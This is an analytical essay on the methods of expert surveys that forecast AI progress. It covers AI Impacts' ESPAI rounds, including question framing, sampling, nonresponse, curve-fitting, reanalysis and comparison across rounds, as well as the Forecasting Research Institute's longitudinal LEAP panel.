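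The questions that come before FAOL may matter more. After asking about four jobs, AI Impacts asks respondents to name an occupation that will be among the last to become automatable and to say when that will happen. Someone who has just chosen a job that is very hard to automate, and given it a date in the next century, would find it hard to say that all jobs will be automatable by 2050. Respondents who get the HLMI question have no such example in mind.

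Grace and colleagues estimated the arrival of human-level AI in a third way. They asked researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years. Asked directly, researchers put HLMI 24 years away and FAOL 93 years away. The projection makes the FAOL date look like the unusual result, but it doesn't show that the HLMI date is right, because a single area should reach human-level performance before all areas do.

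AI Impacts could test these explanations with the respondents it already has. It could give half of the FAOL group the question without the earlier ones about occupations, and half of the HLMI group the question without the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. If either change closed much of the gap, the difference would mostly be a framing effect. If neither did, researchers might see tasks and occupations as different.

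Until someone runs that test, adding a fixed number of years is not a sound way to convert one date into the other. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so a team that had asked only about FAOL would have reported that researchers were becoming much more sceptical.

Part of the reason is that the same change in confidence moves the FAOL date further. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for HLMI rose from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, or about two percentage points a year. The forecast for FAOL rose from 10% by 2037 to 50% by 2116, or about half a point a year. At those average rates, a five-point rise in confidence makes the HLMI date two and a half years earlier and the FAOL date ten years earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date became 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, which is almost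 the same ratio. Both shifts therefore look like the same change of opinion, and the larger one should not count as evidence of a more dramatic change.

### Surveys that cannot extend the series

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey falls in the six-year gap between ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 surveys. They surveyed 296 researchers from the same two conferences about HLMI but reworded the definition, so a difference between their HLMI forecast and the 2016 one could reflect the new wording, a change of opinion, or both.

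Their other results suggest that joining the surveys would be a mistake. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the median respondent gave a 2% chance that HLMI would be extremely bad, for example by causing human extinction. AI Impacts has found a median of at least 5% on such questions in every round. A difference in the survey is a simpler explanation than researchers becoming less worried by 2019 and then more worried again. The task forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues' respondents expected many milestones sooner than people had in 2016, but Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that forecasts for 15 had moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* also gives the 2016 date for HLMI as 2058, three years earlier than in AI Impacts' own series.

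The 2019 survey is still useful for internal comparisons, such as between newly contacted researchers and those who had answered in 2016. Zhang and colleagues could have linked it to ESPAI by giving a random half of their respondents the 2016 definition.

Newer polls have the same problem. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer is therefore three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031. The gap between this and ESPAI's 2042 does not by itself show that researchers cut a decade from their forecasts in less than two years.

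The Cybernews poll can't support that conclusion. It defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, and to do them more cheaply than human workers. Cybernews also accepted people whose work had appeared only as preprints, papers that no journal or conference has yet reviewed. Researchers have probably moved their dates earlier since December 2024, given how fast AI has advanced, but we can't tell from this poll by how much.

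An open question can also give a different impression of researchers' views. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Half of ESPAI's 2024 respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. Both results can be true, because someone may give such a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation this year.

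### Who is on the list

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from whom it draws respondents. AI Impacts widened its frame from two venues to six in 2023, but this probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because the new and original groups held similar opinions. Even if newcomers made up three-quarters of the 2023 sample, they would have had to expect HLMI about 17 years earlier than everyone else to explain the whole fall in the HLMI date.

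AI Impacts could check this only because it knew where each respondent had published. A team that widens its sampling frame needs to record which part of the frame each person came from and report results for the original part separately in every later survey.

A sampling frame can also change while the rule that defines it stays the same. The 2024 round used the same six venues, but the leading AI companies now publish less at them, so the rule probably reaches fewer of their researchers. This matters if those researchers' views differ from those of other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. This is modest evidence because the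 sample was small and not random, but the difference is in the expected direction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that company researchers are 10% of the authors at these venues and expect HLMI in 2032 on average, while everyone else expects it in 2045. The overall average is then between 2043 and 2044. If the companies stop publishing and their share falls to 2%, the average moves about a year later, though nobody has changed their mind. ESPAI's date moved five years earlier between 2023 and 2024. If company researchers do expect HLMI sooner, their shrinking share of authors was pushing the date later over that period, and opinion across the whole field may have moved further than the survey found.

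The simplest remedy is to add a separate sample of company researchers, whom the team could find through staff pages or professional networks, and to publish their answers separately. Merging them into the main sample would give a better picture of the field that year, but the results would no longer be comparable with those from earlier rounds.

Another part of the sample is less clear. The two latest rounds recruited people as follows:

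| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Responses | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Reported response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |

In 2024 AI Impacts removed 472 responses, or 23%, from people it had invited by mistake. Removing them was right, since they were not AI authors, the group the survey is meant to cover. But if similar mistakes went unnoticed in 2023, the two rounds cover slightly different groups, and some of the change between them could come from better data cleaning. The effect is unlikely to be large, because the 472 people would have needed to expect HLMI about 22 years later than everyone else to move a simple average by five years. AI Impacts could show the size of the effect by publishing the 2024 date with those responses put back.

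Response rates also need a consistent definition. Dividing 2,778 by 20,000 gives 14%, not the reported 15%. The number of invitations may have been rounded up, or AI Impacts may have left out addresses that didn't work. For 2024, dividing 2,052 by 19,874 gives the reported 10%. Dividing only the 1,580 analysed responses by all the invitations would give 8%, which would be misleading because many of the people who didn't reply were presumably also invited by mistake.

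### Who answers

Critics of the 2023 survey often started from its most alarming number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* opens with headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure would exaggerate the profession's concern if worried researchers were much more likely to answer the survey.

AI Impacts has a good answer to one form of this criticism, that unconcerned people gave up when they saw the questions. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions, roughly 490 people, left without answering any, compared with the thousands who never opened the survey.

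The thousands who did not respond are the main difficulty, and the evidence about them is more indirect. A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Hamilton's review of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal, so AI Impacts looked up details of many people who had not responded. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Because women were only about a tenth of those invited, their lower participation would change the overall figure by about a third of a percentage point even if their average estimate of some outcome differed from men's by ten points.

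People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI earlier and gave higher chances of disaster, so a perfectly representative sample would probably be slightly more worried than the real one, which is the opposite of what the critics suspect. In each of the first three rounds, researchers who studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America. If people who studied in Asia become a larger share of authors at the six venues, that alone will move the expected HLMI date earlier.

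Some people refuse to answer because of their opinions. An informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that this might explain about 10% of non-responses, though Grace doubts the share is that high. Even if the poll is right, the effect would be small. Of every 100 people invited in 2023, 85 did not answer. If 8.5 of them stayed away because they think the risk is negligible, and the other 76.5 resemble the people who answered, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. AI Impacts reports that on one of its sets of extinction questions, the answer at that point was still 5%.

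That calculation assumes that most non-respondents are like respondents, which nobody has shown directly. The finding that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5% makes that assumption much more plausible for the extinction questions. It is weaker evidence about HLMI, because busy people, or people who find forecasting pointless, might expect HLMI later and still give the same chance of disaster. AI Impacts could repeat the check for the HLMI date, and could compare people who answered at once with people who answered only after several reminders, since the late ones are probably more like those who never replied.

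A trend is more robust than a single result, because a bias that stays the same in every round cancels out. For a simple average,

> bias = share who did not answer × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

Suppose respondents expect HLMI ten years earlier than non-respondents do. The survey's average is then 8.5 years too early at a 15% response rate and 9 years too early at 10%. The bias is serious in both rounds, but the fall in the response rate adds only half a year to the apparent trend.

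The trend becomes misleading if the difference between respondents and non-respondents changes from one round to the next. Suppose respondents expected HLMI two years earlier than non-respondents in 2023 and six years earlier in 2024, perhaps because AI had become more controversial and enthusiasts were keener to give their views. The bias would grow from 1.7 years to 5.4, enough to account for most of the five-year fall between the rounds. Nothing published about the 2024 round suggests that this happened, but the lower response rate is still a reason to repeat the 2023 checks on non-respondents and to treat the five-year fall as less certain than the 13-year fall before it.

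### The cost of publishing late

AI Impacts collected the 2023 answers in October and released a preprint of the results in January 2024. The journal version followed in October 2025. The 2024 results had no early release and took 21 months to appear.

People who needed newer figures noticed the delay. In July 2025 AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for a survey more recent than the 2023 one. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they came out more than a year after that. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still described the 2023 round as the most recent large survey and gave 2047 as the current date for HLMI. By then AI Impacts had for over a year held unpublished answers that pointed to 2042.

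Old survey results can stay in use after new ones appear. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general extinction question from the 2023 survey, word for word. The paper is dated November 2026, two months after the 2024 results came out, but it compares the models with the 2023 respondents. The median answer was 10% among the models and 5% among the researchers. With the 2024 answers, both medians would have been 10%, so a reader who relies on the older figure could wrongly conclude that AI systems are twice as worried as AI researchers. Kauk's main finding, that the models agree with one another far more than researchers do, would probably still hold with the 2024 answers, since the standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points among the models and 23 among the 2023 respondents.

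Publishing quickly also has risks. If AI Impacts had released the 2024 dates within a few weeks, it might not yet have found the 472 people it had invited by mistake. A team can limit this risk by checking who was eligible first. It could then publish the questionnaire and a plain table of medians within about three months, and leave the detailed analysis for the paper. It could label this early version preliminary and keep it online when it posts the final one.

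A preliminary release also helps the team. If people misunderstood a question, outsiders are likely to point it out, and the team can add a better version to the next round.

### Changing a question without losing the series

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, with small edits to task descriptions to keep them accurate. A team that wants to make a larger change should give the old wording to a random half of respondents and the new wording to the other half. Suppose that respondents given the old wording put a milestone 20 years away, and those given the new wording put it 15 years away. The new wording then lowers the answer by five years. If the next round uses only the new wording and the answer is 13 years, opinion has moved by two years, not the seven suggested by a comparison with the old wording.

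The adjustment is imprecise. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 40 years and 500 people see each wording, the margin of error on the five-year difference is about five years in either direction, which is as large as the change in the HLMI date between 2023 and 2024. So a small team may be better off keeping an imperfect question than replacing it with a slightly clearer one.

One round of overlap may not be enough either, because the effect of a wording can change over time. The gap between HLMI and FAOL shrank by 35 years between 2022 and 2023. Subtracting the 2022 gap from the 2023 survey's FAOL date would have given an HLMI date of 2012. Running both wordings for two or three rounds shows whether the gap is stable. If it isn't, the team should publish two separate series.

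New questions should come after the repeated ones, because earlier questions can influence the answers to later ones. For example, a page about job losses placed before the HLMI question could change how people answer it, even if its wording stays the same.

Readers can allow for changes only if they know about them, so the team should publish a log with each round. An entry for the experiment on HLMI might read:

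> In the next round, a random half of HLMI respondents will see a new version of the question that omits the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question has no such instruction, which makes the two dates hard to compare. The headline date will use only answers to the old version.

The log should also cover changes that respondents never see. AI Impacts says its way of finding email addresses has varied in many minor ways, and a new search method could reach more people at universities and fewer at companies. The log should also include payments, the number of reminders and the rule for removing ineligible people, since changes to these could also affect whose answers are counted.

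## Analysing survey rounds so that their results can be compared

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was calculated from 1,714 people's answers, and other reasonable calculations on the same answers give other dates. A team that changes its analysis between rounds can therefore make the results incomparable, even if it keeps the same questions and sampling frame.

### From three answers to one date

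Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To produce what AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the aggregate forecast, analysts first fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times, and two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine each curve. The software picks the two numbers that minimise

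> Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave for a year and p̂ᵢ is the curve's probability for that year. The fitted curve estimates her chance that HLMI will have arrived by any given year. Analysts then average everybody's chances year by year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Without curves, analysts could not combine the two forms of the question. Half the respondents get fixed years and never name a year for a 50% chance. (The longest of the fixed periods is 40 years for HLMI but 50 for most of the other timing questions. Grace and colleagues explain that this began as a mistake in an earlier round, and that they kept it so the rounds would match.)

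Here is an example with three invented respondents, who say how many years it will take to reach each probability:

| Respondent | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Ben | 6 | 20 | 46 |
| Chloe | 32 | 100 | 232 |

Gamma curves fit all three almost exactly. After 22 years Ana's curve is at 88%, Ben's at 55% and Chloe's at 5%, so the average is just under 50%, and it reaches 50% a few months later. An analyst could instead take the median of the three curves in each year, or average the years in which they reach a given probability:

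| Method | Years to 20% | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the curves | 9 | 22 | 83 |
| Median of the curves | 10 | 20 | 36 |
| Mean of the years | 21 | 43 | 77 |

If the survey took place in 2026, the headline date would be 2048, 2046 or 2069.

The median of the three people's 50% years is 20, the same as the result from the median curve. Adamczewski suspected that these two methods always agree but had not written down a proof. They do agree for an odd number of people, because the median curve has reached 50% exactly when more than half of the individual curves have, which is when more than half of the 50% years have passed. With an even number, the results can differ slightly, depending on how the analyst chooses a value between the middle two people's.

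If Chloe multiplied all her answers by ten, the median date would stay the same. The mean of the curves would reach 50% after 24 years instead of 22, but would take about 820 years to reach 80%. The mean of the 50% years would rise from 43 to 343.

The real answers include much more extreme cases. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities in 2023, the median wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years. AI Impacts had coded "never" as 100 million years, and four such answers among the 875 people in this group would be enough to produce that mean. Averaging the curves avoids this problem because a "never" answer counts as roughly 0% in every year of interest.

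The choice between mean and median also changes the result in the real data. In the fixed-probabilities group, the averaged curves reached 50% after 17 years, but the median answer was 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the averaged curves reached 50% after 34 years, while the median respondent gave a 50% chance within 40 years.

### What Adamczewski changed

Adamczewski tested these choices on the 2023 data in a report that AI Impacts published in December 2024. He recommended four changes:

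| Change | Effect | His confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of individual forecasts | Large effect on what readers understand, none on the date | Very high |
| Combine HLMI with full automation of labour (FAOL) | Large effect on the headline | Moderate |
| Use the median of the curves instead of the mean | Large effect on the shape of the forecast | Very low |
| Use flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Minimal | High |

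Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves because a curve with only two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points. When it can't, minimising squared error tends to match two of the answers and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That is a gap of only ten percentage points when measuring squared error, but it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. He tried a different measure of error, which penalises such misses heavily, and flexible curves that pass through all three points.

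Neither made much difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the individual fits were acceptable. In the poor fits he examined, the worst miss was always at the 10% or 90% point, which would also limit the effect on a 50% date. A small team can reasonably keep the gamma curves if its main aim is to continue a series.

Changing from the mean to the median matters more. In every case he plotted, as in the invented example, the median forecast reaches low probabilities later than the mean and high probabilities earlier, which makes the group look more certain. He chose the median largely for convenience, because it gives the same result whether analysts combine probabilities or years.

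He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the result is 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, it falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% can make the geometric mean zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. Analysts can cap the extreme answers, but then the cap largely determines the result.

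The mean of the curves is better than the median for tracking a trend in one way that Adamczewski doesn't discuss: it changes little when only a few people change their minds. On FAOL, he found that opinion about the years 2080 and 2100 splits into large groups near 0% and 100%. When opinion is divided like this, the median can jump from one group to the other after very few people change their answers. Suppose 51 of 101 respondents expect a milestone in 100 years and 50 expect it in 20. If one person moves from the first group to the second, the median falls from 100 years to 20, but the mean of the curves hardly changes.

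The most visible change was to combine HLMI and FAOL, which Adamczewski regards as two versions of one question. More people answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight. The results compare with the old method as follows:

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, old method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, old method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
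| HLMI and FAOL combined, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He argues that when a team publishes two dates, readers pick one, usually the HLMI date. Among the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 results, seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both.

The 2073 date is later than 2047 mainly because it includes the FAOL answers, not because better statistics gave a later date for HLMI. Adamczewski notes that his other settings give very similar 50% dates for each question on its own. The title of a forum post promoting the report, *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, is still fair as a complaint about selective quotation.

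A combined date is useful for a reader who will remember only one number, but it is a poor replacement for the two separate series. It hides an unexplained gap of decades between them, and weighting them equally is a choice. A team can publish the combined date alongside the two original dates.

### Using the open code

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* credits Adamczewski with both the report and the new code. The earlier analysis used a collection of notebooks, files that mix code with its output, and someone had to run the parts by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski published the new code and the data on the code-sharing site GitHub, at *tadamcz/espai*.

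Users of the code choose the milestone, the form of the question, the type of curve, the measure of error and the way of combining the curves. They can change one setting at a time to see how far the estimated date moves. The code covers only the questions about timing, so anyone reanalysing the extinction questions has to write their own.

The mathematics behind the flexible curves is proprietary, and the code gets the curves from a paid service. The repository stores the service's responses for the existing analysis, so anyone can reproduce that analysis for free. A small team would need access to the service to fit these curves to a new round, but not to use the gamma option.

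### Rerunning the earlier rounds

AI Impacts planned to use the new code for future rounds. If it had also adopted Adamczewski's combined forecast as its headline, a journalist comparing his 2073 for the 2023 round with the published 2060 for the 2022 round would have reported that researchers had moved the date 13 years later. With the old method applied to both rounds, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier.

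When a team changes its method of analysis, it should reanalyse every earlier round with the new method and publish both the old and new series. The old series lets readers check that the change of method did not produce the trend, and the new one lets them compare the latest result with earlier ones. If a result rises in one series and falls in the other, the team should say so prominently, because the trend then depends on the method.

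Before applying a new method, the team should check that its new code can reproduce the old results. Adamczewski's rerun of the old method gave 2047 for HLMI, matching the published date, but 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116. The FAOL curve rises so slowly that six years correspond to about three percentage points or less. Still, a team that published 2110 without comment would make the forecast appear to have fallen by six more years since 2022 than it had.

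The rerun has to include data cleaning, and one set of cleaning rules should apply to every round. In 2022 AI Impacts replaced "never" with the longest wait that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 results were not sensitive to the exact number. That holds for averaged curves, but averaging the years themselves would produce a huge and meaningless change between rounds. Analysts also discard answers in which the probability of a milestone falls as time passes, and convert a calendar year such as "2033" into a wait of ten years.

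If a team no longer has the raw answers from an early round, it can't reanalyse that round, so it should keep calculating the old measure for as long as it wants to compare later rounds with that one.

### Why the 2022 date is both 2059 and 2060

AI Impacts changed the 2022 survey's forecast date from 2059 to 2060 after revising its code and data cleaning, but rounding alone could also move a date by a year. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave the original date and a wait of 37 years. AI Impacts also published a more exact wait of 36.6 years, which can be used to check whether rounding explains the change.

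Counting 36.6 years from the start of 2022 gives August 2058, and counting from early July, the middle of the survey period, gives February 2059. Both dates round to 2059, so the revision must have changed the estimate itself.

Rounding may have made the revision look larger than it was. Grace and colleagues still describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years, even though they date it to 2060. Both figures make sense if the revised wait was slightly over 37 years, counted from the middle of 2022. The reanalysis may therefore have added only about five months.

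A one-year difference matters little by itself, but mixing the versions causes errors. The dates in Portfolio fall by two years from 2016 to 2022 and by 12 from 2022 to 2023. In the survey paper they fall by one year and then 13. Adding the first change from Portfolio to the second from the paper gives a total of 15 years, but the real total is 14 in both versions. Confusion is even easier because the newly contacted researchers in a different survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, also gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, but they answered in 2019.

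Even within one paper, Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 in the text and 2138 in an appendix. A team can prevent most of these problems by publishing a single table that gives results to one decimal place, states the starting date for the count, and carries a version number that changes with each reanalysis.

### Sampling error and disagreement

The shaded band around a survey forecast can show either uncertainty about the average or disagreement among respondents. In the ESPAI papers it shows only the uncertainty, as a 95% confidence interval for the average curve. Analysts draw many random samples from the respondents, with replacement, and recalculate the average each time to estimate how much it might have differed if chance had selected other respondents.

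The number of people who answered the HLMI question rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023. That alone would make the band about half as wide, even if opinion were equally divided in both years. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower band in 2023 does not mean researchers' predictions had converged.

Adamczewski shows disagreement by shading the area that contains the middle half of individual curves. In his combined forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation at between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. He also tried wider bands, but one containing 95% of the curves filled almost the whole chart.

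Some of that range comes from differences in wording, because it combines answers from people who saw different questions. The range is still the most useful of his changes and the easiest to adopt. For a short summary, he recommends giving two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single 50% date. A team can do the same for each question separately, so that its results stay comparable across rounds.

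### Testing the change from 2022 to 2023

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check for significance in the fixed-probabilities group. A few answers of "never" would dominate an ordinary comparison of averages and make it useless. Yuen's test removes a set share of the highest and lowest answers in each round, commonly a fifth at each end, and compares the averages of the rest. Their version also uses a computer to draw repeated random samples from the data and estimate how often chance would produce such a large difference.

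The trimmed average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with an interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, but the interval ran from 13 to 62 years. The size of the FAOL change is therefore much less certain than readers might assume from the headline figure of 48 years.

The paper's text gives the p-value for HLMI as .0001, while its appendix gives 0. A p-value from random resampling cannot really be zero. The other p-values in the appendix are all multiples of 0.0002, which suggests that the test used 5,000 random samples and that none produced a difference as large as the one observed. It would be accurate to report the p-value as "below 0.001".

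The test also gives a rough idea of how precise later comparisons could be. If the 2024 answers were as spread out as before, and the same share of respondents saw this form of the HLMI question, the margin of error on the change since 2023 would be about plus or minus four years. The five-year fall in the HLMI date would then probably be real, but the true change could be anywhere from one to nine years.

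### Dates and distances

A survey can report when respondents expect HLMI or how far away they think it is. The two are easy to confuse, because time passes between rounds:

> change in date = years between rounds + change in distance

If people always say "25 years away", the distance never changes and the date slips by one year every year. If they keep to the same date, the distance shrinks by one year every year. The series for HLMI looks like this, using 2059 for the 2022 round because it matches a wait of 37 years:

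| Period | Years between rounds | Change in distance | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 6 | −8 (45 to 37) | −2 (2061 to 2059) |
| 2022 to 2023 | 1 | −13 (37 to 24) | −12 (2059 to 2047) |
| 2023 to 2024 | 1 | −6 (24 to 18) | −5 (2047 to 2042) |
| Whole series | 8 | −27 | −19 |

In its first report on the 2022 round, AI Impacts described the wait as about eight years shorter than in 2016. This was correct, but six of those years had passed between the two rounds, so the expected date had moved only about two years earlier.

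A constant distance can also come from careful answers. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has the same 2.7% chance every year should always put the 50% point about 25 years away. A person who doesn't change her view of AI should even expect her date to move slightly later. Suppose her forecast matches the 2023 aggregate, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If 2027 passes without HLMI, she can rule out the first 10%. Her new 50% date is the year in which her old forecast reached 55%, which is several years after 2047. The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round, even though the passage of time alone would have pushed it slightly later.

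The distinction also affects how to read significance tests. Grace and colleagues ran theirs on the predicted wait. About 15 months passed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so people who still predicted the same date would have given a wait about 1.3 years shorter. Subtracting this from the 12.5-year fall for HLMI leaves about 11 years, so the conclusion still holds.

The conclusion is less secure for some individual tasks. The wait for AI that can transcribe speech in noisy conditions fell by 2.7 years, a statistically significant change with an interval of 1.1 to 4.4. But that interval includes 1.3 years, the time between the two rounds, so the respondents may not have moved the date at all. To show that a date has moved, a team should convert each answer to a calendar year before running the test.

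## Following the same panel of forecasters over time

In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, whereas AI Impacts compares one group of researchers with another. The institute can therefore subtract each person's earlier answer from their later one, so a change in who answered isn't mistaken for a change of mind. This works only for people who keep answering, and taking part every month may also change what they think.

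### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute recruited the panel's members. The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, people working on leading AI models, and researchers at policy institutes. It added people from TIME magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and let invitees recommend others.

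By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Of the about 4,000 people on the lists, 280 took part, a response rate of 7% if the institute invited all of them. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. The remaining 59 of the 339 experts presumably came from recommendations and the TIME lists.

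The experts who joined also differed from those invited. In the first wave, 28% of those who joined had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees. The institute corrects for this by raking, a common method in opinion polling that adjusts each person's weight until the panel matches the invited group on several traits at once, including age, gender and employer. Weighting brought the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and the share at top AI laboratories to 16%, and left the main results almost unchanged.

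That is good evidence that the known differences don't explain the results. But raking can't correct for differences of opinion among people with the same traits. If the more sceptical laboratory staff ignored the invitation, their views will still be missing even if each of the other staff is counted about twice.

The superforecasters were much easier to recruit, and 60 of the 67 invited joined. Most of the participants from the public had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies. Weighting makes this group match the American population on age, income, party and other traits, but its members are still unusually practised at answering such questions.

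| Group | Size | Pay per wave | Median time per wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Public | About 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The institute also gives prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for the best written rationales. It keeps its criteria for judging the rationales secret so that forecasters can't write to please the judges.

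### What a wave contains

Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, usually on a new topic. Panelists see the resolution criteria and, where possible, a recent value. They give a probability, a single number or three quantiles (25%, 50% and 75%), and explain their answer in writing. Panelists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves.

These explanations help show why two forecasts differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP paper, discusses the chance that AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The body that awards the prize waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding it. Mayland found this rule and gave a 2% chance by 2027 but 40% by 2030. Someone who shared his view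 of AI but missed the rule could have given a much higher figure for 2027. If she learned of the rule before the institute repeated the question, her forecast would fall even though her opinion of AI had not changed.

Background information can cause the same problem. When the panel forecast the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI, the institute gave 2% as the current value, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4.1%. If the institute repeats the question with the corrected figure, some forecasts will probably rise for that reason alone. To separate this effect from real changes in panelists' views, the institute could show each panelist her old forecast beside the corrected figure, ask what she would have forecast if she had known it, and then ask for her forecast today.

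### The first repeated question

The institute planned to start repeating questions in the second year but started slightly earlier, in the eighth wave (April and May 2026). It again asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

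Panelists divide 100% among the levels, which gives each person an expected level. Someone who gives 50% each to levels 7 and 9 has an expected level of 8. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
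| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters closed about half the gap between themselves and the experts. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

The institute's summary gives no margin of error, but those percentages allow a rough estimate. If individual changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is around 0.9 levels. The margin of error is then about 0.12 for the experts and 0.25 for the superforecasters, so both rises are probably real. The passage of time can't explain them, because the deadline stayed at 2040 and AI had nine months less to have an effect.

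Some of the individual movement is probably noise. A person torn between levels 8 and 9 may choose one in July and the other in April without having learned anything. The institute could measure this noise by asking a few dozen panelists the same question twice within two weeks.

The size of the change is hard to interpret because an average treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture, and nobody knows whether panelists see them that way. The institute also reports the level each person considered most likely. Among matched experts, the share who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. Those experts could have moved up from level 7 or down from level 9, so a table of how many people moved from each level to each other level would be more informative.

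One repeated question is not enough to show a trend, and the published highlights of the next two waves include no other repeats. The later one, the tenth wave, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers new questions about the benefits of AI.

### Dropout

The institute was right to compare only people who had answered both times. Suppose 80 panelists give a milestone a 55% chance and 20 give it 30%, for an average of 50%. If the 20 leave before the next survey, the average rises to 55% although nobody has changed their mind. Even if everyone who stayed had lowered their forecast by three points, the average would still have risen to 52%. Comparing the people who stayed with their own earlier answers correctly shows no change in the first case and a three-point fall in the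 second.

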